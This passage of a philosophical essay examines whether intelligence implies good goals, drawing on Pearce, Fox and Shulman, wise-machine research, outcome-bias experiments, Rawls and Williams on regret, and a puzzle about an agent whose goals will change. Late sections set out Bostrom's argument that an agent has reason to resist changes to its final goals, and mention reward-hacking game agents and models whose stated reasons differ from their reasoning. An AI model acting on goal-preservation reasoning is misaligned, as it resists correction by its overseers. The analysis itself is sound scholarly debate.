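So whether the nanny is stupid depends on its goal. If it wants what its engineers meant by happiness, the drip is a bad means, and even people who judge intelligence only by how well it achieves goals will say so. If it wants only a high score on some measure of happiness, it may know what the engineers meant and still have no reason to do it. Knowing that it can make mistakes should lead it to check whether the drip gives the highest score, but doesn't give it a reason to want something else. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but that doesn't give them a reason to stop.

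### Understanding other minds

The philosopher Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that indifference to other people is a failure of understanding. He accepts that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests, and that they know their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks we should judge a mind by how adequately it represents the world, including what other beings feel, and that someone who merely knows another person is in pain represents very little of that pain.

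Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see a touch on someone else's body feel it on their own. He says someone who felt every other being's pain as her own couldn't wantonly hurt others. He calls a mind that fully grasped every point of view a "full-spectrum superintelligence". He thinks ordinary people fall short of it almost as sociopaths do, because evolution favoured creatures that experience themselves as the centre of the world.

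Pearce's argument resembles Plato's about distance in time, except that here a pain seems smaller because it is someone else's. Plato had no good answer to people who judge a distant pain correctly and still care less about it. Pearce has a better answer, because feeling a pain usually includes wanting it to stop. But an agent that felt a stranger's pain could also stop feeling it by dulling its own senses.

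Gordon Worley, a reader of Pearce's essay, raised a more serious problem. Humans seem to model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, but a superintelligence might not. It could then predict exactly what a victim would feel, say and do without feeling anything itself. Another commenter replied that such a mind could "take over the world" but would still not count as full-spectrum, because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This reply preserves Pearce's conclusion by separating full intelligence from power. Pearce allows that an insentient machine might convert all matter into something terrible without understanding what it was doing.

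In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find that kindness benefits it, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that a highly intelligent AI is unlikely to become benevolent in any of these ways unless its designers make sure of it.

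LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki article that Fox edited with others, argues that what makes humans kind may not make a powerful AI kind. People cooperate partly because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in societies that punish misbehaviour. These incentives work between agents of roughly equal power, but a much more powerful AI could ignore them. Humans also sometimes start being kind for the rewards and end up valuing kindness itself, an idea the article attributes to Kant. The article describes this change as unlikely in a powerful AI because, as Häggström also argues, an agent that changes its goal usually becomes less likely to achieve the original one.

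Pearce would answer that his superintelligence doesn't need incentives or a change of heart, because it already feels what others feel. But its kindness then depends on how it represents other minds, and nobody has shown that every highly capable mind must represent them that way. Fox and Shulman therefore have the stronger argument about minds in general, though Pearce may be right about minds built like ours.

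Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that people tacitly assume a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Some historical evidence supports such a link in humans. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. But the regime dismissed and persecuted Jewish scientists, so many of those who left didn't need moral insight to see that they should. Armstrong's example of the weapons scientist Shirō Ishii shows that any such link has exceptions.

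### Intelligence without wisdom

Those who say that the embezzler is intelligent but not wise need to explain what wisdom adds. Sternberg offered an explanation in 1998, two decades before his work on adaptive intelligence. In his balance theory, wise people use their knowledge and skills for a common good. They balance their own interests with those of other people and of larger things, such as a community or the natural environment, over both the short and the long term. They also decide whether to adapt to their surroundings, change them, or find new ones.

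By this standard, the manager who pollutes the ocean may be very intelligent, but he counts only his own gain of 6 units, while his neighbours and later generations lose 11 between them. He should stop if he gives their losses more than about 55 per cent of the weight he gives his own gain, since 55 per cent of 11 is about 6. Under the theory he must give the others some weight, but Sternberg leaves the amount to people's values, so two people could both weigh the interests carefully and still disagree about the factory.

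*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on metacognition, which here means monitoring and managing one's own reasoning. The paper treats wisdom as a set of abilities for handling problems that calculation can't solve. For example, a person's values may not fit on a common scale, or she may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

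In such cases people rely on rules of thumb, which often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Metacognition helps people collect the information a rule needs, choose between conflicting rules, and notice when a rule gives an absurd result. Johnson and colleagues describe a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She has to recognise the limits of her knowledge, ask for his view, consider whether his experience fits this patient, and be willing to defer to him.

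Johnson and colleagues think that AI systems have only rudimentary metacognition. Language models can sometimes tell whether a step in an easy mathematics problem was in the right direction. But they often make up an answer when they don't have one, and they struggle to understand their own goals and abilities and to judge the strength of their evidence. The researchers expect better metacognition to make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

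Existing tests mostly check whether an AI system's confidence matches its accuracy. If it assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Johnson and colleagues want to test for more than this, and suggest starting with tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The tester describes a social dilemma in detail and asks what should happen next and why, then raters score the answer against criteria fixed beforehand. The dilemmas should be new, because familiar ones appear in the systems' training data. Some should concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues also want such systems introduced slowly, because no test can fully predict real-world behaviour.

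The raters would score the reasons a system gives. Johnson and colleagues themselves report that current models' explanations don't always match the reasoning that produced the answers, and they warn that a system could copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. So a high score would show that a system knows what wise reasoning looks like, but not that it reasons this way when it acts.

Even perfect metacognition wouldn't make the embezzler honest. It could help him steal, because he needs to know what he doesn't know about the auditors and when to ask someone who does. Most of what Johnson and colleagues describe would help an agent pursue almost any goal, so people who judge intelligence by means-end skill can count it as part of that skill.

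Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most accounts of it also include concern for others. They suggest that putting the common good first may often be the best policy even for a selfish agent, because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and care about their reputations. This is the argument from incentives again, and Fox and Shulman's reply to it still applies if one agent is much more powerful than the rest. The embezzler also has a strong incentive to look honest, but can do so without being honest.

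### Whether the difference is only in words

Two people may agree about everything the paperclip maker will do, even if one says it lacks intelligence and the other says it is intelligent but lacks wisdom. Both may expect it to find excellent means and never give up paperclips for anything better. In 1998 Sternberg treated concern for a common good as part of wisdom, but he later included a similar concern for the species in his definition of adaptive intelligence. The choice of word doesn't change any prediction about the agent, but it can have practical effects, which is why Stanovich wanted to keep "intelligence" for what intelligence tests measure.

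The disagreement becomes factual if someone claims that the ability to judge goals develops together with other abilities. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't easily remove the ethical ability from an AI without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

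Suppose developers train two copies of a system on engineering and forecasting for the same amount of time. One copy also learns to weigh goals against each other and to consider how its actions affect people, while the other spends that time on more puzzles. The developers then ask both to find a fault in an unfamiliar power grid, a task that doesn't involve judging anyone's goals. If the rest of intelligence depends partly on the ability to judge goals, the copy that never learned to do so should find the fault less often. If judging goals is a separate ability, that copy should do at least as well.

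The two conclusions also suggest different predictions about a Go program that becomes more generally capable while its developers reward it only for winning. If judging goals comes with general intelligence, the program should eventually start abandoning games for things that matter more. If the two are separate, it should keep playing until someone trains it to stop. The experimenters would have to state the program's final goal beforehand, because otherwise anyone could use Häggström's answer to Lindenfors to explain away any result.

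The evidence so far comes from simpler systems, and it favours the view that skill at reaching goals is separate from the ability to judge them. Dung points out that AI systems that learn from rewards can become very good at maximizing nearly any reward their developers choose, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have found ways to score by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill did not lead them to stop. But playing a video game requires far fewer abilities than running a company or a hospital, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained on.

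## Does regret show that the decision was bad?

Someone who judges agents by their goals can call a choice bad even if nobody regrets it, as with the stamp collector who dies content. The argument from regret instead infers from the regret that the choice was bad. The simplest reason to doubt this inference is that a good choice can turn out badly through bad luck. Suppose a bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50. Its average value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. A woman who can easily afford to lose 50 takes the bet and loses. Like the nurse who lost the draw, she has outcome regret but no ground for decision regret.

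With the odds reversed, the bet loses 35 on average. A person who takes it and wins has made a bad decision, even though the outcome gives no cause for regret.

### Expected and actual performance

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw the distinction behind these two cases in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They write that rationality maximizes expected performance, while perfection maximizes actual performance. The rational choice depends on the measure of success, what the agent already knows about its surroundings, the actions it can perform, and everything it has perceived so far, rather than on what happens next.

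In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and flattens him. They doubt that his obituary would call him an idiot. Judging his decision by its outcome would be unfair, and it would also set an impossible standard, because nobody could build an agent that always does what turns out to be best unless it could see the future.

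However, an agent's ignorance doesn't excuse its decision if it should have looked first. Russell and Norvig fault someone who crosses a busy road without looking and is hit by a lorry, even though he didn't perceive the lorry. Given what he knows about busy roads, crossing without looking is too risky, and he could have improved his prospects by looking first.

We can calculate how much the woman should be willing to pay for information before she bets. Suppose she could pay a fee to learn whether she would win. She would then bet only when she was going to win, so her expected gain would be 0.9 × 100 = 90 minus the fee, compared with 85 if she bets without asking. The information is therefore worth up to 5. If the fee was 2 and she didn't pay it, she has reason for decision regret after all. If it was 6, she was right not to ask, even though asking would have kept her from losing 50.

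Russell and Norvig also warn against letting an agent's opinion of its own performance define success, because the agent could then achieve perfection by deluding itself. They mention people who fail to win a Nobel Prize and then decide they never really wanted one. A person who chose badly may therefore have no regrets, because she has convinced herself that she chose well.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

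Decision analysts consider the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether other people apply it. In the first of five experiments, they gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students read versions that were identical except for who made the decision and whether the operation succeeded.

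Across all the matched pairs of cases, the students rated decisions 0.7 points higher on average when things went well. They gave the successful version the higher rating in 44 per cent of pairs and the failed version in only 9 per cent. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online after publishing their hypotheses and methods. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or remember an earlier rating.

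| Average rating of the decision to operate | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect was clear, and larger for physicians than for patients. The larger gaps in the replication don't prove that the bias is stronger than Baron and Hershey thought, because the designs differ and the replication used only one scenario. Neither study included people who learned no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this replication as successful and records no others.

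The participants may have meant something else by a good decision. In the replication, only 44 people, about 6 per cent, said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count. If most people call a decision good when it turns out well, everyday usage gives some support to the view that long-run results determine whether a decision was good. But these participants answered after they had rated the decision, and some may have been defending their ratings. The 44 who rejected outcomes as a standard also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), so they at least made a mistake by their own standard.

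Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using gambles with stated odds, such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated the gambler's thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how a gamble he had declined would have turned out. When he took the safe $200, they rated his thinking at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

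In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on thinking and decision making to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown. In two versions, the classmate chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. If every proportion was equally likely to begin with, a red first card raises the chance of another red card from the unknown deck to two in three, so switching was a mistake. A black first card lowers the chance of red to one in three, so switching was right. The classmate who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won. Yet after a win, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After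 a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey think that people apply a rule that usually works to cases where it doesn't. When we don't know what someone knew, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, which is why governments investigate accidents but seldom successes. Suppose a thousand people take the good bet and a thousand take the bad one. About 100 of those who took the good bet will lose, as will about 900 of those who took the bad one, so an observer who knows only that someone lost should be 90 per cent confident that he took the bad bet. If only 100 of the 2,000 bettors take the bad bet, that figure falls to about 32 per cent. Once the observer knows which bet someone took, the loss is no further evidence about whether the decision was bad.

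Participants in these experiments judged other people's decisions. Baron and Hershey did not test whether people judge their own decisions the same way, but they suspected so, and thought it could make people smug when they succeed and lead them to blame themselves when they fail. If they were right, much of what feels like decision regret is actually outcome regret. The woman who lost 50 will be tempted to think she should have known better, even though she already knew all she could have known.

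### Never having to blame oneself

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) builds a standard of choice on avoiding this kind of self-blame. He first distinguishes two kinds of rational plan. An objectively rational plan is the one a person would choose with full and accurate information about what each plan would be like to live through. A subjectively rational plan is the best one a rational person can choose with the information available. It may turn out badly, but only because the person's beliefs were understandably mistaken or incomplete, not because the person reasoned hastily or was confused about what they wanted.

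Someone who has followed an objectively rational plan won't regret it, though he may regret that his circumstances offered nothing better. If his plan was only subjectively rational, he may well regret it, but he has no cause for self-reproach. This is close to the distinction between outcome regret and decision regret. Rawls concludes that a rational person acts so that he "need never blame himself", however his plans work out. Any risk he takes must be one he could still defend after the worst result he had reason to foresee.

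The principle doesn't require endless planning, because Rawls thinks people should deliberate only until the likely improvement is no longer worth the time and effort, much as the woman should pay 2 for information but not 6. He says that even a dislike of deliberating isn't irrational if the person accepts the consequences. It becomes irrational when it leads to misfortunes that the person would admit he should have thought ahead to avoid, and the shopkeeper would have to admit this about the second page.

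Rawls also denies that a lack of regret proves a plan rational. Someone may be perfectly satisfied with his life because it never occurred to him to live in a way he would have found much better. And a person who lives on impulse may, by great luck, end up with the life he would have chosen after careful thought.

On the student's loan, Rawls sides with Plato. He thinks a person may give a future aim less weight because it is less likely to come about, but not merely because it lies in the future. In his view, we should see our lives as wholes, and each of our earlier and later selves should be able to accept the plan. The student, with her discount factor of 0.8, gave little weight to the payments her later self would have to make, so by this standard her later self has a complaint and her decision regret is correct. Hume would answer that Rawls has only told her what to care about. Rawls's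 reason for caring about one's future self is that someone who cares no more about her future self than about strangers does not see herself as one lasting person. That may be true, but a person could accept this description of herself and still not care about her future self.

### Gauguin and the painter who fails

Bernard Williams denies that good reasoning can protect us from self-reproach in this way. In *Moral Luck* (reproduced by Information Philosopher), he imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with serious claims on him so that he can paint. The painter cares about those claims and knows what neglecting them will mean, but he can't know whether he has the ability to be a great artist. Williams argues that only success can justify his choice. Success would give him a basis for thinking he was justified, which he would lack if he failed, but the people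 he left may still have every right to reproach him.

Williams argues that no rule could have settled in advance whether Gauguin's choice was justified. A rule that excuses great artists is no use to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule that excuses anyone convinced of his own greatness rewards obstinacy and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable doesn't help, since it is hard to see what would make it so. Williams asks whether Gauguin should have consulted professors of art.

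Only some kinds of failure would prove the painter wrong. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends his painting, he has sacrificed the others for nothing, but he will never know whether he was right about himself. Williams calls this extrinsic luck, because it comes from outside the project. If he arrives, paints for years and turns out to have no great gift, the project itself has failed, and Williams calls this intrinsic luck. He draws the same distinction with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Vronsky. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her new life would have ended without being a mistake. Instead, the relationship can't meet the demands she places on it, and this refutes the hope that was her only justification for leaving.

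The first of Williams's two objections to Rawls's principle is that it would require too much caution. If I must answer to my later self as I would to another person, I am something like a trustee of that person's money. A trustee may not gamble with a child's inheritance, even if all the winnings would go to the child, and the gamble is still wrong if it succeeds. So the principle should forbid many risks that people may reasonably take with their own lives, but Rawls seems to leave open how bold a person should be.

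His other objection is that our choices help shape the standards we later judge them by. A Gauguin who stayed at home might come to value his family above everything, while the painter in Tahiti might value painting above all that he gave up. To compare the two lives neutrally, we would need a common measure of satisfaction, and Williams sees no reason to think one exists. Even if I reason as well as possible today, I can't guarantee which standard I will use when I look back.

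This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to choose so as never to feel regret, but less of one for the claim that an intelligent choice can end badly. Suppose two painters have the same evidence about their talent, consider it equally carefully and sail on the same ship, but only one proves to be a genius. On Williams's account, only the genius can justify his choice to himself, but he reasoned no better than the other painter. A friend who wanted advice about a difficult decision would have no reason to ask him rather than the other. Williams doesn't deny this, since he is writing about justification, and he expects such people to think as rationally as their situation allows.

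Williams also describes a regret that involves no fault, which he calls agent-regret. A lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child will feel something that a passenger beside him does not. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted too readily that the accident had nothing to do with him. He may want to do something for the family, and learning that an insurance company had paid them would not settle his unease. Williams thinks it would be insane to insist that a rational person never feels this way.

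The driver desperately wishes he had taken another road, but he need not believe that he *should* have, given what he knew. Outcome regret can therefore be intense and directed at one's own action, so we can infer little about the quality of a choice from how strongly someone regrets it.

### Being glad afterwards

Gladness may be no better than regret at proving whether a choice was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how people use expected gladness to make decisions. One evening she was deciding whether to work on her paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This looks like good reasoning, and people use it for larger decisions too, such as whether to take a well-paid job that would leave little time for their families.

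The same reasoning gives odd results in other cases. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking about having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that she would love the child and would never wish she had waited. If her future gladness determines what she should do, she should have the baby now, but most people would say she should wait.

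A drug might make a person feel glad while ruining her judgement, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that her expedition had succeeded. Harman sets these easy cases aside because the young mother is neither drugged nor deceived. It is reasonable for her to be glad that her child exists.

Harman suggests that a tempting principle lies behind the reasoning: if I reasonably expect that I will later reasonably prefer something, and that I will then be at least as well informed and as good a judge of value as I am now, I should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs because they regard a better-informed future self as a kind of expert. For example, if I know that an expert will reasonably be 80 per cent confident of rain, I should be 80 per cent confident too.

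But if the girl waited, she would also be glad she had. She would probably love the child she had at twenty-five just as much and would not wish she had given up her education to have a different child. As Harman notes, the same reasoning then supports both having a baby now and waiting, so it must go wrong somewhere.

An expert's approval is useful only if the expert might have disapproved. If the girl has a 95 per cent chance of being glad whichever option she takes, predicting her gladness can't help her choose between them. In the case of the paper, Harman would presumably have been less pleased the next day if she had gone to the film, so her prediction does help her choose. To use such predictions properly, a person has to make one for each option and compare them.

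The same problem affects advice from people who have already chosen. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of motherhood, even if she can't imagine the experience beforehand. Harman considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they will think of how glad they are that their own children exist.

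R. Jay Wallace (2013) argues in *The View from Here* that loving someone involves being glad without reservation that they exist, which commits us to accepting whatever their existence depended on. The young mother therefore can't wish, all things considered, that she had waited. But the reasons for waiting were good when she decided, and her love for the child doesn't change that. Wallace says much the same about Gauguin. Success may give him a life he can't regret, but that wouldn't make it right that he left his family.

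The mother can have decision regret without outcome regret. She can judge that she should have waited, given what she knew at fourteen, and still not want anything to have gone differently. The woman who lost 50, by contrast, wanted a different outcome but had no reason to want a different decision.

### How well regret tracks mistakes

Regret may also be an unreliable sign of a mistake in everyday life, because it can change with time. We would expect a reliable sign to stay about the same as long as a person learned nothing new about the decision. *The Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1995) reviews evidence that regret shifts. In one study, people read about two students who were unhappy at their colleges. One transferred and the other stayed, and both choices turned out badly. About three quarters of readers expected the one who transferred to feel more regret at first, but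 63 per cent expected the one who stayed to feel more in the long run.

People describe their own lives in a similar way. When participants compared their most regrettable action and their most regrettable failure to act from the past week, 53 per cent regretted the action more, compared with 16 per cent when they looked back over their whole lives.

Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons. People do more to repair the results of action than of inaction, for example by leaving a bad marriage, and they find more consolation in what they learned from acting. The fears that held them back seem weaker as the years pass, so they can no longer see why they did nothing. And nobody knows how well a missed opportunity might have gone, so there is no limit to what people can imagine they lost. At least two of these reasons suggest that long-term regret is a poor guide to whether a decision was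 bad. A man who has forgotten why he was afraid to change careers at thirty, when he had two small children and no savings, is no longer judging the decision on what he knew at the time. But his fears may also have been exaggerated, and he may now see them clearly. The pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) found that people can come to regret being far-sighted, which is awkward for an argument that uses regret against the short-sighted. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (hyperopia is long-sightedness), they asked students to look back on choices between work and pleasure during a recent winter break or one from a year earlier, and asked former students about breaks from decades before. The longer ago the choice was, the more people regretted having worked too much and enjoyed themselves too little. They also felt less guilt about indulgence and a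 stronger sense of having missed out.

A student who spends the break studying may therefore approve of it after a week and regret it after forty years. If regret decided whether the choice was intelligent, we would need to say when to measure it, as the builders of the dam did. The later judgment isn't obviously better, because a graduate who has had a comfortable salary for decades may take it for granted and notice only the parties she missed. Still, the finding shows that looking further ahead doesn't guarantee less regret, and that a person can give the future too much weight by her own later standards.

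Some people are also less happy with choices that had better results. Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed 548 students at eleven universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. A questionnaire measured how far each student tried to find the best possible option instead of settling for one that was good enough. Students who scored high found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and had more negative feelings throughout the search.

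Dissatisfaction is not quite the same as regret, and salary is only one part of a good job. The students also weren't assigned a way of searching, so anxious people may both search harder and enjoy the results less. But the researchers found that the high scorers dwelt more on options they had not taken, which is how regret arises. Someone who compares one offer with thirty others will nearly always find some way in which another was better. If she would have felt the same regret after taking any of the others, her regret is no better evidence about her choice than the young mother's gladness was about hers.

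People would not necessarily choose better without regret. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2004) studied five patients with damage to the part of the brain just above the eyes. The patients and a group of healthy people chose repeatedly between two wheels of fortune that showed the possible wins and losses and their odds. Sometimes they saw only the result of the wheel they had chosen, and sometimes they saw the results of both.

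Healthy people were pleased to win 50 if the other wheel would have lost 200, but upset if it would have won 200. The patients were pleased to win and displeased to lose, but the other wheel's result made little difference to them. During the task, healthy people began making choices that avoided future regret. The patients did not, and they also ended up with less money.

The study can't show that the missing regret caused the poorer choices, because it had only five patients and damage to this area can affect other abilities, including learning from reward and punishment in general. It does fit Williams's remark that, in ordinary decisions, regret over how one deliberated expresses itself as a resolve to think better next time. An agent without such regret might repeat a mistake that others would correct.

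The healthy participants were also comparing their result with the rejected wheel's, which Baron and Hershey would criticise. When the odds are on display, the rejected wheel's result has no bearing on whether the choice was good, just as the gamble's hypothetical win was irrelevant to the man who took the safe $200. Comparing results may help people over many choices and still mislead them about a particular one.

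### The regret that counts

Regret counts against the intelligence of a decision only if it is decision regret and is correct. The agent must have been able to find a better option with the information it had, or with information worth getting. The regret is only evidence of the mistake, so the shopkeeper would have chosen just as badly if he had died before the fourth payment or been too proud to admit his error.

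How strongly regret suggests a bad decision depends on what else we know. If we know only that someone bitterly regrets taking out a loan, we may reasonably suspect a mistake, but if we can read the contract and find out what the borrower knew, we should judge the decision by those facts and disregard the regret.

In judging an agent, what they do after a mistake matters more than the mistake itself. Suppose the shopkeeper signs another contract a year later and again reads only the first page. His new regret reflects worse on him than the old one, because he already knew the danger of leaving pages unread and ignored it. A second losing draw would not reflect badly on the nurse, because her first loss gave her no reason to change her mind. Regret can also matter before a choice. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats the regret we would later feel at abandoning a plan as a reason to stick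 to it.

Whether the student's decision was bad still depends on which of her two rankings we should use to judge it, and no further facts about the loan, her information or her feelings will settle that.

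## When the agent knows its goals will change

When the student signed for her loan, she didn't know that a child would change how much she cared about later years. Other agents can foresee such a change, and they have to decide whether a goal they don't yet have should count now. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* bases an argument about intelligence on such a case. An agent wants only to produce cups. It knows that on New Year's Eve its final goal will change to producing paperclips, and the only action it can take is to start a paperclip factory. The post's question is when the agent will start it.

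He expects believers in the orthogonality thesis to answer "at New Year", because until then the agent doesn't care about paperclips. He thinks an intelligent agent would start now. The definition he quotes describes intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent already knows it will want paperclips from January. In an exchange under another of his posts, *Alignment is not intelligent*, he explains that he thinks it more intelligent to judge an outcome by the goal the agent will have when the outcome arrives than by its current goal.

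Commenters objected to the word "desired". Before New Year the agent does not desire paperclips, so getting them in January doesn't count as success under its current goal. The contributor answered that the agent doesn't hate paperclips either, and that once its goal changes it will be better off with some already made. The reply was that this is better from the later perspective but irrelevant from the current one.

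Another commenter suggested describing the agent as having one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". Such an agent should start the factory early enough to be ready, but the case then no longer involves a change of final goal. Someone else proposed treating it as two agents, a cup lover that ceases to exist at the end of the year and a paperclip lover that replaces it. The cup lover would sacrifice paperclip capacity to make a few more cups before the year ended.

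*Alignment is not intelligent* gives an earlier form of the puzzle, in which the factory needs six hours before it produces anything. The contributor put it to three chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini chose 6 p.m. on 31 December, and Claude chose midnight. Six o'clock makes sense for an agent on a production schedule, and midnight for one that ignores paperclips until it wants them, so the chatbots' disagreement shows at most that the question is ambiguous.

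### What starting the factory costs

The number of cups the agent would lose by starting early matters a great deal, but the posts don't give it. Suppose starting now would yield 1,000 more paperclips than waiting.

| | Change in cups | Change in paperclips | Best by the present goal | Best by the later goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting early is free | 0 | +1,000 | Either | Start now |
| Starting early uses up clay and time | −10 | +1,000 | Wait | Start now |

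If starting the factory early loses no cups, the agent has no reason to prefer starting now or later. One commenter described the agent as a program that evaluates every option, picks the one that leads to the most cups, and chooses at random if several are equal. It might start the factory today or at New Year. We could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of paperclips without losing any cups, but the rule wouldn't make the agent any better at making cups. Much of the appeal of the contributor's answer comes from this version, in which the agent can help its later self without giving up any cups.

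The two standards conflict if starting now means giving up 10 cups. An agent that starts anyway is knowingly trading some of the only thing it wants for something it doesn't want. The contributor has to call that intelligent, even though it is a mistake by the standard of means-end skill.

The conflict is sharper if the new goal reverses the old one. Suppose the agent will want as few cups as possible from New Year onwards. It should hide the cups it has made to serve its present goal, so that they are harder to destroy later. The contributor's principle implies that it should instead prepare to destroy them, by gathering them in one place and buying a hammer.

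A commenter tested the principle with a similar human case. You like helping people, but a genetic disorder gives you a 1 per cent chance of becoming a violent psychopath who wants to torture them. Would you note down their weaknesses and addresses in case they become useful, or avoid collecting such information and warn them about yourself? The contributor replied that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself, but also to order some torture equipment in case you failed. His reply is consistent, but it sounds monstrous. We can also object to it without appealing to morality, because someone who wants these people to be safe makes them less safe by ordering the equipment.

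### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom calls his general argument about such cases goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals. Häggström's paperclip maker reasoned this way when it refused to switch to conservation.

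Suppose the cup agent will have made 1,000 cups by New Year and would make another 1,000 next year if its goal stayed the same. If its goal changed to making paperclips, it wouldn't make the second thousand cups, and if its goal were reversed, it would also smash the first thousand. So the agent has a reason to prevent either change, and a stronger reason to prevent the reversal. But if it cares only about how many cups it makes this year, and not about what happens to them afterwards, it has no reason to prevent either.

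Bostrom argues that an agent that wants there to be cups next year already has a reason to resist having that goal changed. One commenter thought the agent would resist only if its goal included a clause against being changed, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a clause. In the contributor's puzzle, the agent lets its goal change because the only thing it can do is start a factory.

Bostrom also describes reasons an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might want to satisfy others' preferences about its goals. It may want to become an agent motivated by compassion. Or it may delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes too many resources given how unlikely it is to matter.

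People seem more relaxed about such changes. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want experiences that only a parent can have. If so, they welcome the change because of their present goals. The example then doesn't support the contributor, who needs a reason independent of present goals.

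Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires agents to protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She no longer has the goal when she declines, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

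In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and his co-authors hold that an agent isn't irrational for setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

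The critic is right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue. If she wanted only to paint for as long as she felt like painting, she would be no worse off for losing the goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but denies that dropping it is irrational. Even if he is right, this shows only that the cup agent may drop its goal, not that it should spend cups on paperclips in December.

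### Scoring the future by later goals

We can write the two standards as sums. Let *V*₀ be the scoring rule that expresses the agent's present goal, let *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on be the rules it will have at later times, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states of the world at those times. An agent that judges by its present goal maximizes

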